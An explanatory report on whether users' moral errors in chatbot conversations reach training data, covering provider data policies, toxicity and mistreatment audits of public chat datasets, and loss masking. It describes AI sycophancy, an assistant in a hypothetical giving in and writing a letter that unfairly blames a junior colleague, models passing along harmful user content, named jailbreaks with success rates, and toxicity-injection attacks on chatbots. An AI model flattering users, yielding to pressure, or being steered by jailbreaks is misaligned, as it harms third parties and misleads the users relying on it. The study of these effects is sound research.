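# Whether users' ethical mistakes in AI conversations are carried into training data and learned by models

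## What a user's ethical mistake is, and how a chat model learns

Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. Hundreds of millions of people use these assistants for work and, increasingly, for advice about their own lives. The companies keep many of these conversations and train later models on some of them. Users sometimes behave badly in these conversations, for example by asking for help with a lie, insulting the assistant, or convincing themselves that they were right when they were wrong. Carry-over is the process by which such a mistake enters the training data and changes how a later model behaves, possibly towards people who had nothing to do with the original conversation.

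### Four forms of moral error

A user's ethical mistake is an act or judgement in a conversation that is wrong by a stated standard. Users make such mistakes when they ask for help with wrongdoing, abuse the assistant, make a false or self-serving moral judgement, or approve of a bad reply or disapprove of a good one.

The most familiar ethical mistake is asking for help with something wrong, and using a machine seems to make this easier. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) summarises experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which people requested more dishonesty when they could give a machine a high-level goal than when they had to dictate each action. The machines were also much more likely than human delegates to carry out fully unethical instructions. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) reports that models could identify breaches of research integrity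 when asked to, but did not always refuse to help with the same requests.

Abuse of the assistant is a different act, but simple detectors confuse the two. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, audited 777,453 English conversations from 2023, most of them from a site where visitors try out and compare models. They searched for word patterns that suggest hostility or coercion toward the assistant and compared the matches with the dataset's toxicity labels. Only 10.2% of the matching messages had a harassment or hate label. Of 223 messages with a harassment label but no match, 8.1% targeted the assistant, and most of the rest asked it for toxic content, such as racist jokes. After correction for false alarms, 0.90% of user messages mistreated the assistant. That figure still includes attempts to override the model's rules, and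 it describes a testing site rather than everyday use.

Users can also be abusive while asking for help with an innocent task. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, built 448 five-turn conversations of this kind. In 62 of the 384 conversations that escalated, about one in six, the assistants had stopped unconditionally by the end.

A self-serving moral judgement is harder to spot because users often phrase it as a question. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. They chose only posts where readers had voted against the writer. On average, eleven models then in use responded to 51% of the posts by saying the writer was not at fault. One writer had hung rubbish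 on a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable, according to The Decoder. In 1.5 million Claude conversations, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a pattern of users asking "am I wrong" or "who is right", sometimes about conflicts at work, and accepting the replies, some of which even divided the blame by percentage.

Users can also make mistakes when they rate replies. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic replies (replies that agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or good judgement) about 9% higher in quality, although the same replies left them less willing to repair the conflict. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users made the reverse error, giving an objective assistant a mean respect rating of 3.66, against 4.47 for the most sycophantic one. Users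 can make these mistakes in good faith, since a sincere report that a reply felt good can still reward a bad reply. When 500 people tried three assistants for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 54.6% chose to go on talking to the sycophantic one, and they tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful.

### The manager's letter

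Suppose a manager makes a mistake and asks an AI assistant for a letter that blames a junior colleague for it. The assistant objects that this would be unfair. He asks again, perhaps adding that the junior colleague should have caught the problem, and the assistant writes the letter. The letter is good, and he gives it a thumbs-up.

In this exchange, the user asks for help with a wrong and approves of a bad reply. If he half believes his own excuse, he also makes a self-serving judgement. Nothing in the exchange is abusive, illegal or toxic, so neither of the detectors that Zeng and colleagues compared would have much to flag.

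Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) work on this difficulty in *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*. They look for moral errors in the assistant's half of the exchange, judging whether a reply to a given prompt is morally wrong and how it should change. The wording of a call to shoot immigrants makes the wrong obvious, but a reader has to infer the hostility in a proposal to donate a boat "for them to go home". The manager's letter is harder still to judge, because its wrongness depends on who made the mistake. Someone who read only the letter would take it for an ordinary complaint about an employee.

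The assistant's change of course is also plausible. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested models that read both images and text, and had a user contradict the models' first moral judgements. Accuracy then fell for every model on one benchmark but often rose on another, so a model that gives way under pressure is sometimes correcting a bad first answer.

### Error or disagreement

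Few people would defend the manager, but other cases are less clear, and not every broken rule or refused request involves a moral error. The models in *Blind Refusal* (2026) declined 75% of the time to help users get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Someone who wants to evade such a rule may be doing nothing wrong, but a researcher who used refusals to measure wrongdoing would count the refused request as an ethical mistake.

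Some disagreement also survives careful thought. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) observes that reasonable people disagree deeply about what one ought to do, and treats uncertainty as the rational response. In *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, Peterson (2024) separates everyday ethical actions, where a model can be compared with common human judgement, from political ideology, where there is no consensus to compare it with. Even a single exchange may support several competing judgements, so Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, attached 99,000 rules of thumb to 38,000 pairs of prompts and replies without claiming to settle which judgements were right.

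A majority vote doesn't settle what counts as an ethical mistake. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that human preferences are evidence about what an AI system should do but not the final standard, because a majority's values can seriously burden a minority. Some procedure has to distinguish legitimate differences in values from preventable harm.

Every study of moral error therefore has to choose a standard. Cheng and colleagues let Reddit voters judge the conflicts in their dataset, and they acknowledge that their human responses probably reflect American norms. Chen and colleagues use a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into foundations such as care and loyalty. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* uses professional norms for responsible research.

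Sharma and colleagues instead ask whether a conversation pulls users away from their own values, and they reject the idea of training assistants towards predetermined "good" values. If the manager really does value his career above fairness, the letter serves his values well, and by this measure nothing has gone wrong. The person it harms isn't in the conversation and can't give the reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A standard centred on the user can miss wrongs done to third parties, so we can infer little from a low count about how common those wrongs are.

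### How training changes a model

A model consists largely of weights, the numbers that training changes and that all the model's users share. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates the basic step with an unfinished sentence: "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training compares these probabilities with the word that actually follows. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual word. If that word is "right" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the error is about 1.6; at 0.5, it is about 0.7. Training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, then repeats the process on more text.

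Pretraining repeats this over a vast collection of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any text, decent or not, but it isn't yet a good assistant.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same kind of correction to example replies, so that the model learns to reproduce them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's examples as ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". Preference training uses comparisons or ratings to make approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. Sharma and colleagues outline a common method, which is to train a separate preference model to predict which replies people will favour and use its predictions to score replies.

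Developers can then use that score in reinforcement learning. The model writes its own replies to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI says it considers, among other things, whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its written rules for model behaviour and liked by users. The weight given to each affects the result. The stages overlap in practice. Developers now also generate training examples from written principles, though Sharma and colleagues say human feedback still plays a central role.

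### Why the chat itself teaches the model nothing

The model's weights stay fixed while the manager is typing. The model works from its context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at one time, which holds the conversation so far along with any instructions and documents. The assistant stopped objecting and wrote the letter because of new text in that window. The next customer, in a fresh chat, gets a model with the same weights as before. Learning happens later, in a separate step that OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes as "further training" on people's conversations, unless they opt out.

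Per-user memory is easily confused with training because the assistant seems to have learned something. ChatGPT's memory began as saved notes, and in April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called "dreaming" that draws memories from a user's chat history. Anthropic lets Claude search a subscriber's past conversations and bring relevant passages into the current one. In both cases, the memories reach the model as text in the context window, and the model's weights don't change.

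If the manager comes back a month later and the assistant describes his junior as careless, it is using memory, which stays within his account. If his mistake had carried over through training, a stranger who asked for a similar letter after a model update would meet less resistance than before. An assistant echoing a user's own slant back to him is therefore almost no evidence about training.

Saved memories can also become training material if the user has left the setting for improving the model switched on, as OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* explains. They would still have to go through a training run before the model could learn from them.

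### Three routes, and what each needs

The manager's chat could reach a later model through his words, the assistant's reply or the rating.

If training also reduced the model's error in predicting the user's words, the model would get better at producing requests and excuses like his. Developers can prevent this with loss masking, which leaves chosen words out of the error calculation.

If the chat becomes an example for supervised fine-tuning, a later model would learn from the assistant's reply. It would learn to write the letter, and perhaps also to object once and then comply as soon as the user insists.

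The rating marks the reply as good, and preference training or reinforcement learning can then make similar replies more likely without copying any text. It is rather unclear which behavior this reinforces. The feedback that Sharma and colleagues studied applied to whole conversations, so a thumbs-up like the manager's might reward the polished prose, giving in to the manager, or even the objection.

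For any of these routes to carry a user's mistake into a model, four conditions must hold. The provider must keep the chat and select it for training. The training must then use the chat in a form that teaches the mistake. A developer could instead mark the letter as the bad reply and the objection as the good one, which would teach the opposite lesson. Finally, other training must not correct the result. Such correction does happen, but it can fail. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, OpenAI concluded that the changes, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

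As a probability, this is a product:

P(carry-over) = P(kept) × P(selected, if kept) × P(teaches the error, if selected) × P(not corrected, if taught)

If each of the four factors is given an invented value of one half, their product is one in sixteen. Real values could be far lower, and one letter among millions of examples would hardly shift the weights on its own, so the effect depends on how often the same kind of exchange recurs. But the factors are not independent, so multiplying their overall averages could give too low a figure for a chat like this one. When a user rates a reply, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and may train on it. The manager's thumbs-up therefore helps to keep the chat, may make it more likely to be selected, and labels the letter as a success.

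## Which conversations are stored for training, and how much wrongdoing they contain

Whether the manager's letter can reach a training set depends first on which account he used. OpenAI may train on the chat if he used a personal ChatGPT account and never changed the settings, but by default it does not train on chats in an employer's ChatGPT Enterprise workspace.

### From chat to training set

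Data sharing is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Users who object must turn off a setting labelled "Improve the model for everyone". Someone who has just used the assistant to write a convenient letter has no particular reason to look for that setting.

The provider also has to keep the chat long enough to use it. Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise, according to Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of company policies, reports that Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default and let users change that to three or 36 months.

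Before training, a company may remove details that identify the user. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data, and Anthropic separates rated chats from the user's account ID. This protects privacy but leaves the wrongdoing in the text. Without the junior colleague's name, the letter would still show how to shift blame onto a subordinate, and a later reader would be even less likely to find out who had really made the mistake.

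People read some of the chats. Google has reviewers look at a subset of Gemini conversations and keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the history. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta, and the workers said they routinely had access to information that identified users. A reviewer who read the manager's whole chat would at least see the assistant's objection, which is a better clue than the letter alone.

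A person or program then has to select the chat, and companies disclose very little about how they choose. Their policies mostly state that they "may" use a conversation. A company with permission to use a billion chats might train on all of them, a small sample, or only the ones with a rating, and its customers couldn't tell which.

### Personal and business accounts

In autumn 2026, the rules for personal accounts looked roughly like this. The rows for Google, Meta and xAI follow Engadget.

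| Company and assistant | Training on personal chats | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | On by default | Switch it off for new chats, or use a temporary chat |
| Anthropic, Claude | On unless the user declines | Switch it off at sign-up or later, or use an incognito chat |
| Google, Gemini | On by default | Switch off "Keep Activity", which also stops Gemini saving chats to the history |
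| Microsoft, Copilot | None for foundation models in the app released in August 2026 | No training switch in the new app |
| Meta, Meta AI | On by default | No opt-out in the US; an objection form in the UK and EU |
| xAI, Grok | On by default, including public posts on X | Switch it off in the privacy settings |

Anthropic did not adopt this arrangement until August 2025, when it rewrote its terms and gave existing users a deadline to accept or decline. Before then, it trained on consumer chats only with the user's explicit consent. The data it may now use includes the entire conversation, coding sessions and data from its browser extension. It excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copies that content into the chat. If the manager had pasted in his colleague's emails so the assistant could help find fault with them, the emails would count as part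 of the conversation.

Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* reported in August 2026 that Google would train by default on photos and other material that people upload through Search, unless they opt out. It also reported that Meta had begun to offer an incognito mode in which its servers process the query and store nothing.

Business customers get the opposite default. OpenAI doesn't train on content from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, or from its API, which lets other companies' software use its models, unless the customer chooses to share that data. Microsoft likewise doesn't use what organisations type into Microsoft 365 Copilot to train foundation models, the large general models on which such products run. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, in which organisations get by default a protection that consumers have to ask for or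 can't get. Paying for a personal subscription doesn't give consumers the business default, since OpenAI's consumer default covers Plus and Pro as well as Free.

The chats usable for training therefore come disproportionately from people's personal accounts. They would include many private quarrels and excuses, along with any work people do outside their employer's systems. The manager may well have preferred to use his personal account for a letter like this one.

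Coding assistants have much the same split. Microsoft owns both GitHub Copilot, a tool for programmers, and the separate Copilot chatbot. Windows Central's *Microsoft's GitHub is going to start using Copilot interactions to train AI* (2026) quotes GitHub's announcement that from 24 April it would train on inputs, outputs, code snippets and their context from Free, Pro and Pro+ users. They can opt out, and GitHub excludes its Business and Enterprise customers, according to Tech Newsday's *GitHub Copilot to train on user data by default* (2026). OpenAI's coding tool Codex has a separate setting for material from the user's coding environment, and turning off the main ChatGPT switch doesn't change it. A developer can ask such a tool to hide a known defect from a client, and the request may look like any other programming task.

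### What Microsoft changed in August 2026

Reports conflict on whether Microsoft trains on Copilot chats. Engadget describes a "Training on conversation activity" switch that is on by default, and in November 2026 Business Today was still telling readers how to turn it off. But the Dutch consumers' association Consumentenbond (2026) wrote on 8 October that Microsoft had stopped training on Copilot chats after an update in August.

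Each account is correct for one version of the app. On 18 August 2026, Microsoft released a new Copilot app for web, desktop and mobile. Microsoft says it doesn't use prompts, responses, file contents or feedback from this version to train foundation models, and the privacy controls it lists for the app don't include a training setting. Microsoft still trains on conversations in the old app unless users opt out.

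Under the old rules, Microsoft also didn't train on chats from Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea or Vietnam, or on chats from people who were under 18 or hadn't signed in. The statement for the new app makes no regional distinction. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, found a matching change in Microsoft's general privacy statement. The September version no longer contains a sentence about training on Copilot data "in some markets".

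So Consumentenbond is right about the current app. But Microsoft's promise covers only foundation models. The company still uses conversation data to "provide and improve" Copilot, which could include training smaller models, such as ones that detect abuse. The promise also leaves open what happens to chats Microsoft collected under the old rules.

This reverses an earlier announcement, *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*, in which Microsoft said it would soon begin training on consumer chats and gave thumbs-up and thumbs-down selections as an example of what its models could learn from. Anthropic made the opposite change in 2025. A user's chats can therefore become usable or unusable for training within months, even if the user does nothing differently.

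### Ratings, old chats and flagged chats

Rating a reply can make a chat available for training even if the user has opted out. OpenAI may then train on the entire conversation. Google makes the same exception to the opt-out for feedback on Gemini, according to Business Today and Consumentenbond, and Consumentenbond advises its readers not to use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Anthropic also treats a rating as permission to train on a chat. Microsoft does not do so for its new Copilot app, at least for foundation models.

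The manager could therefore have opted out months ago and undone it for this one chat by giving a thumbs-up. This exception probably also affects which kinds of chats opted-out users contribute. If they contribute only the chats they rated, those are chats in which a reply pleased or annoyed them enough to click, and a reply that helps someone do wrong can please them very much.

Opting out generally doesn't cover past conversations. OpenAI promises only that it won't train on new conversations, Microsoft's opt-out in the old app covers future conversations, and Engadget warns that companies can still use old chats. Grok's switch goes a little further, according to Engadget, because turning it off withdraws a user's posts and chats from future training. No setting removes what a model has already learned. King and colleagues point out that a company that has deleted a conversation may still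 be using it in a model trained earlier.

It is harder to tell what happens to chats that break a company's rules. When Microsoft suspects a violation in the old Copilot app, it has people review the conversation, and users can't opt out. OpenAI may review even temporary chats for abuse, although it doesn't train on them and generally deletes them after 30 days. King and colleagues found that all six companies in their study appeared to keep some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. A chat containing a serious violation may therefore stay on a company's servers longer than an ordinary one.

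It may still be kept out of the general training data. Microsoft says it applies "rigorous content filtering" to Copilot's training data, but doesn't explain what the filter removes. Companies can also deliberately use conversations that contain wrongdoing to make their models safer. OpenAI does something close to this with Daybreak, an access programme for more sensitive work. It may use content from Daybreak sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if the user has switched sharing off. It says this is to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. A request for help with an attack could then become an example of what to refuse.

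### What the policies leave out

King and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of these rules. They started from the main privacy policies of six large US developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) as of May 2025, and followed the links to the documents that covered each company's chatbot. They found 28 documents, including six for OpenAI, and coded them by hand because they didn't trust language models to do it accurately.

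They concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. This was least certain for Amazon, whose privacy policy did not address the matter. The researchers relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot, in which Amazon told users that it might review and retain their interactions to improve its AI models. Four of the six companies also seemed to include chats from teenagers. The finding about defaults was accurate at the time and accounted for a change that Anthropic had announced before publication, but Microsoft's new app has since made it out of date for Copilot.

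The documents left out much of what the researchers wanted to know. Only Microsoft described removing specific identifying details from chats before training. The other companies may do so too, but the researchers couldn't tell from the documents. They could confirm only for Anthropic and Google that feedback was used as training data. Model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a model, might fill some of these gaps, but King and colleagues left them out of their study, noting that they are optional and follow no standard. They also expected little from California's law on training data transparency, which requires only high-level summaries.

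The larger difficulty is that a privacy policy only states what a company allows itself to do. Outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's policy whether it trained on the manager's chat, on one chat in a thousand, or on none from that month. They also can't tell whether a chat was used as an example to copy, as a pair of replies to compare, or as a case for a safety filter. For the earlier formula, the rules give some indication of whether a provider keeps a chat, but no number for how likely the provider is to select one.

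### Public chat datasets

A conversation can also reach a model without its provider's involvement, because researchers and website operators collect and publish chats. Outsiders can read these chats.

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT on a public site in exchange for permission to record and release the conversations. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to accept an agreement and then confirm it before starting. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses, in 68 languages. They used automatic tools to remove names, phone numbers and similar details before publishing.

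The site ran on OpenAI's API. Under its current rules, OpenAI doesn't train on API traffic by default, but the conversations still became training data because the people who ran the site had collected them. What happens to a chat depends on everyone who handles it, including the operator of any website or app between the user and the model.

Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on the raw conversations gathered up to mid-July 2023. The resulting assistant, WildLlama, scored 6.35 on a test in which GPT-4 grades answers out of ten. Two other open assistants of the same size scored 6.13 and 6.26, and GPT-3.5 scored 7.94. WildLlama is a documented case of a model trained on ordinary users' chats that had little cleaning. The test measured how useful the answers were, so the score doesn't show whether the model also learned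 bad conduct.

LMSYS-Chat-1M is about the same size. It contains a million conversations with 25 models from 2023, recorded on the demonstration site for the Vicuna model and on Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models. ShareGPT holds about 94,000 conversations that ChatGPT users shared.

Some chats become public more or less by accident. King and colleagues report that OpenAI let search engines index conversations that users had shared by link, until a public backlash made it remove the feature. They found that Amazon also made shared Nova chats available for search engines to index, without the user's name. Developers collect much of their pretraining text from the open web, so a public chat could enter the training data of several companies' models, whatever setting its author had chosen.

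### Toxic messages in WildChat

Zhao and colleagues measured toxicity in WildChat by running two automatic classifiers over every message. They used Detoxify, an open tool that scores text for toxicity, and OpenAI's Moderation tool, which checks for categories such as harassment, hate, violence and sexual content. They counted a message as toxic if either classifier flagged it.

| | Detoxify | Moderation | Either | Both |
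|---|---|---|---|---|
| User messages | 8.12% | 6.05% | 10.46% | 3.73% |
| Chatbot replies | 3.91% | 5.18% | 6.58% | 2.50% |

The two tools agreed on only about a third of the user messages that at least one of them had flagged. When the researchers checked messages that only one tool had flagged, they found that most were toxic, so each tool had missed many.

One message in ten counted as toxic, but a toxic message isn't necessarily a moral error. Of the user messages that Moderation flagged, 88.51% were sexual. Someone who asks for an erotic story about adults may have broken the provider's rules without wronging anybody. Moderation flagged only about 0.7% of user messages for anything other than sexual content, and some of those will have been crime fiction or questions about history.

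The replies matter too, since a model trained to reproduce replies learns from that half of the exchange. In the first two months, the chatbot's messages were toxic more often than the users' were. The share of toxic replies then fell sharply, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an update OpenAI made to its models in late June 2023. When a model declines bad requests, its replies are mostly clean, so the same user behaviour can produce quite different training data depending on the model.

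A small group of people can also produce much of one kind of material. Many users pasted in jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model ignore its rules) that they had copied from the internet. One jailbreak, Narotica, appeared 3,903 times from about 211 users, an average of more than 18 times each, and 62% of the replies to it were toxic. The best-known jailbreak, "Do Anything Now", came from more people but worked only 16% of the time.

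### Mistreatment of the assistant in LMSYS-Chat-1M

Zeng and colleagues audited English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M for mistreatment. They used search patterns for eight categories: profanity, insults, threats, jailbreaks, sexual coercion, aggressive demands, identity-based hate, and manipulation through false claims of authority. They compared the matches with labels from OpenAI's Moderation tool.

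At least one of the two detectors flagged 4.96% of user messages when every Moderation category was counted. To measure mistreatment, the researchers kept only the harassment and hate labels from Moderation, excluding categories such as sexual content and violence, which reduced the share to 3.00%.

The two detectors hardly overlapped. Simple agreement between them looks excellent, at about 97%, but this is only because each leaves nearly every message alone. Two detectors that flagged messages at random, at the same rates, would also agree about 97% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could:

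κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The counts reported by Zeng and colleagues give a kappa of (0.972 − 0.968) / (1 − 0.968), or about 0.12, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

A match also didn't prove that a user had mistreated anyone. The researchers had a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judge a sample of the flagged messages. It confirmed 82.4% of the jailbreak matches but only 11.5% of the profanity matches, since people also swear in stories and in text they want translated. The patterns for aggressive demands often caught harmless instructions to answer yes or no. Zeng and colleagues then scaled down each group of flagged messages by the share that had held up:

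| Flagged by | Messages | Share confirmed | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search patterns only | 28,515 | 39.5% | about 11,260 |
| Harassment or hate label only | 13,244 | 8.1% | about 1,070 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | about 1,130 |

The total is about 13,500 of 1.5 million user messages, the 0.90% that the researchers report. About half of the confirmed pattern matches were jailbreaks, demands or sexual requests, so plain insults and threats are even rarer.

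The estimate could also be too low. One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found mistreatment in four. If that rate held for all unflagged messages, the missed cases would far outnumber those the detectors caught. Twenty-nine messages are much too few to show this, but they make 0.90% doubtful as an upper limit.

Of the messages that the search patterns flagged, 37.4% were exact copies of an earlier one. Copies were most common among the jailbreak matches, where they made up about two thirds. A developer who removed duplicates before training would therefore remove many of the flagged messages without targeting them.

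Users tended to try a jailbreak in their first message, whereas insults and threats became more common as a conversation went on. In conversations of at least twelve user messages, the share with insults, threats and similar hostility rose from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth. Users were hostile in 3.16% of messages that followed an apology from the assistant, against 1.66% of those that followed other responses. The researchers warn that the apologies may not have caused the hostility, since both may result from a conversation that is going badly. More than half of the apologies they checked contained nothing else. A provider that collects a whole conversation because of one rating also collects these hostile messages.

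### Why these figures give no general rate

Both datasets come from people using free chatbot sites, mostly in 2023. Many of them came to see what the models would do, and people testing a model's limits write different messages from people who want help with a tax form.

In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the share of conversations with harassment ranged from 0.54% for an early Claude model to 7.21% for FastChat-T5, a small open model. Most of the variation between models was already present in users' first messages, which suggests that the models' replies didn't provoke most of it. Zeng and colleagues conclude that some models attracted hostile users, although they can't rule out that people also adapted their opening message to the model.

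The way researchers collect the chats matters at least as much. Zhao and colleagues ran the same Moderation tool over several datasets and found that 6.05% of user messages were toxic in WildChat, 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 0.16% in ShareGPT, where users chose which conversations to share. WildChat and ShareGPT both consist of ChatGPT conversations, yet their rates differ nearly fortyfold. The rate in a provider's own pool, which holds several years of chats from people who mostly assume nobody is reading, might fall anywhere in this range or outside it.

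### The wrongs these tools cannot find

Detoxify, like the two detectors in the audit, would flag almost nothing in the manager's chat. If he got impatient and typed "just write it", a pattern for aggressive demands might flag that message, but for its tone rather than for what he was asking. A researcher using these tools would count the chat as clean.

The low figures for toxicity and abuse therefore do not show that a training set contains little wrongdoing. Polite deception, unfair blame and self-serving excuses are probably more common in these conversations than threats and slurs, though none of the figures above can confirm this. Counting them would require judging whole conversations against a stated moral standard, and often knowing facts that the user left out. Sharma and colleagues came closer because they examined the interaction between user and assistant instead of searching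 for offensive words, but their standard can miss harm to someone outside the chat, such as the junior colleague.

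## What a model learns from the text of a stored conversation

Suppose a company selects the manager's chat as an example for supervised fine-tuning. Training usually treats his messages very differently from the assistant's replies.

### Loss masking

Supervised fine-tuning measures error in the same way as pretraining, with a switch added for each word:

L = −Σ m_t log p(x_t | x_<t)

Here x_t is the word at position t, x_<t is everything before it in the chat, and p is the probability the model gave to that word. The switch m_t is 1 or 0, and L adds up the errors only for words where it is 1. Developers usually set it to 1 for the assistant's words and 0 for the user's. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the switch and sums the error over the reply, which gives the same result.

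Suppose the manager types that his colleague should have caught the problem, and the model assigns the word "caught" a probability of 0.05. Without a mask, that word would add about 3.0 to the error. When the mask sets m_t to 0, the word adds nothing, so training doesn't push the model towards writing excuses like his.

Suppose that when the letter begins, the model gives a probability of 0.2 to the letter's first word and 0.6 to the first word of a second objection. The letter's first word has m_t = 1, so it adds about 1.6 to the loss. Training reduces that loss by raising the 0.2, and since the probabilities have to add up to one, other openings become less likely, probably including the objection.

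The mask leaves the manager's messages in x_<t, so the model learns to write this kind of letter in response to this kind of request, though not to make the request itself. The manager's error therefore affects the weights through the assistant's compliance.

Training only on the final reply teaches the model to give in when the user insists. If m_t is also 1 for the assistant's first reply, the model at least gets some practice at objecting before it gives in.

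If the assistant had refused both times, the manager's conduct would have been just as bad, but training on the chat would make a model more likely to refuse.

Supervised fine-tuning has no built-in way to mark a reply as a bad example. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues point out in *The Cringe Loss* (2022) that standard training treats all its data as positive examples, and they add a second term to the formula to make unwanted replies less likely. Without something like this, the model is trained to imitate any letter in its training set.

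### Wrong content that the assistant repeats

Whether the mask covers a passage depends on who wrote it, but the assistant's replies often repeat users' words. The manager might write the letter himself and ask the assistant to make it sound more professional. The mask would then cover the accusation in his draft but not in the assistant's polished version.

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured how readily models pass such material along. They used a model without safety training to write harmful passages, and kept 1,357 that OpenAI's Moderation tool flagged, in ten categories such as hate, self-harm and graphic violence. They then asked nine models to perform nine ordinary tasks on each passage, including translating, summarising and polishing it, which made 12,213 requests per model. The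 models ranged from older ones such as Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Translation requests produced harmful replies most often, 51.2% of the time on average, compared with 40.0% for summaries and 31.9% for polishing. The rate fell to 7.1% when the task was to write new posts on the passage's topic. Rates also varied widely between models. Averaged over all nine tasks, Llama 3 gave harmful replies 4.3% of the time, GPT-5.2 35.5%, Gemini 3 Pro 38.9% and Qwen3 43.8%. Newer models weren't reliably safer, since GPT-4 Turbo, which is much older than GPT-5.2, gave harmful replies 21.7% of the time.

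The harmful content in these replies came almost entirely from the user's passage. Chu and colleagues had another model score how closely each harmful reply followed the passage on a scale of 1 to 5. Translations, summaries and polished versions all averaged above 4.9.

It's debatable how many of these replies were wrong. Chu and colleagues compare the models with professional translators, whose code of ethics calls for refusing material that could harm the public interest. But a court or a content moderator may need an accurate translation of a threat, so a user who asks for one hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. The same reply could help or harm depending on who asked, and the training example usually won't include that information.

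Chu and colleagues tested what models write but didn't train any on the results. The formula suggests what would happen if a developer did. The copied words have m_t = 1, so they count toward the error, but they add little to it because they are easy to predict when the passage they came from is already in the context. Training would probably teach the model little of the passage's content. It would more likely teach the model to go ahead with the task instead of stopping, because that is where the model's predictions and the stored reply may really differ.

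### Training on the user's side of the chat

Some chatbots have learned directly from what users type. Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, studied dialog-based learning, in which developers periodically retrain a chatbot on its recent conversations. The chatbot learns to imitate the human's messages rather than its own, so that it doesn't reinforce its own failures.

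Training a chatbot to reply as its users do makes sense if the users are good conversation partners. If a user answers a friendly greeting with an insult, the next version of the chatbot learns to do the same. It would learn from the manager's chat to answer an objection with an excuse.

Weeks and colleagues give the real example of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations with people on Twitter. Microsoft quickly withdrew it after users fed it toxic language. They say little technical information about the incident is available, so they ran their own attacks with automated agents posing as users. Agents that wrote toxic remarks to suit the conversation made the chatbot more toxic than agents that used random remarks from a dataset did. Chatbots that had already learned from conversations chosen for qualities such as empathy were more resistant to the attacks.

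Raw chat logs in pretraining data are also normally unmasked, like any other text, so m_t is 1 for every token. If someone publishes the manager's chat on a website and a developer collects the page for pretraining, the model would learn a little about writing both the manager's excuses and the letter. Adolphs and colleagues describe an older version of this problem. People online often answer one toxic remark with another, and dialogue models trained on those exchanges tend to do the same.

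### UserLM-8b, a model trained to be the user

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) reversed the loss mask to build a model that could stand in for a human user when researchers test assistants. They trained it to predict what users type, using the assistant's replies only as context.

UserLM-8b was trained on 343,951 English conversations from WildChat, out of the 384,336 left after near-duplicates were removed. GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what each user wanted, and UserLM-8b learned to produce the user's next message from that summary and the chat so far. It also learned to produce a marker for the point where the user stops replying. Its training started from the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3, before any training as an assistant.

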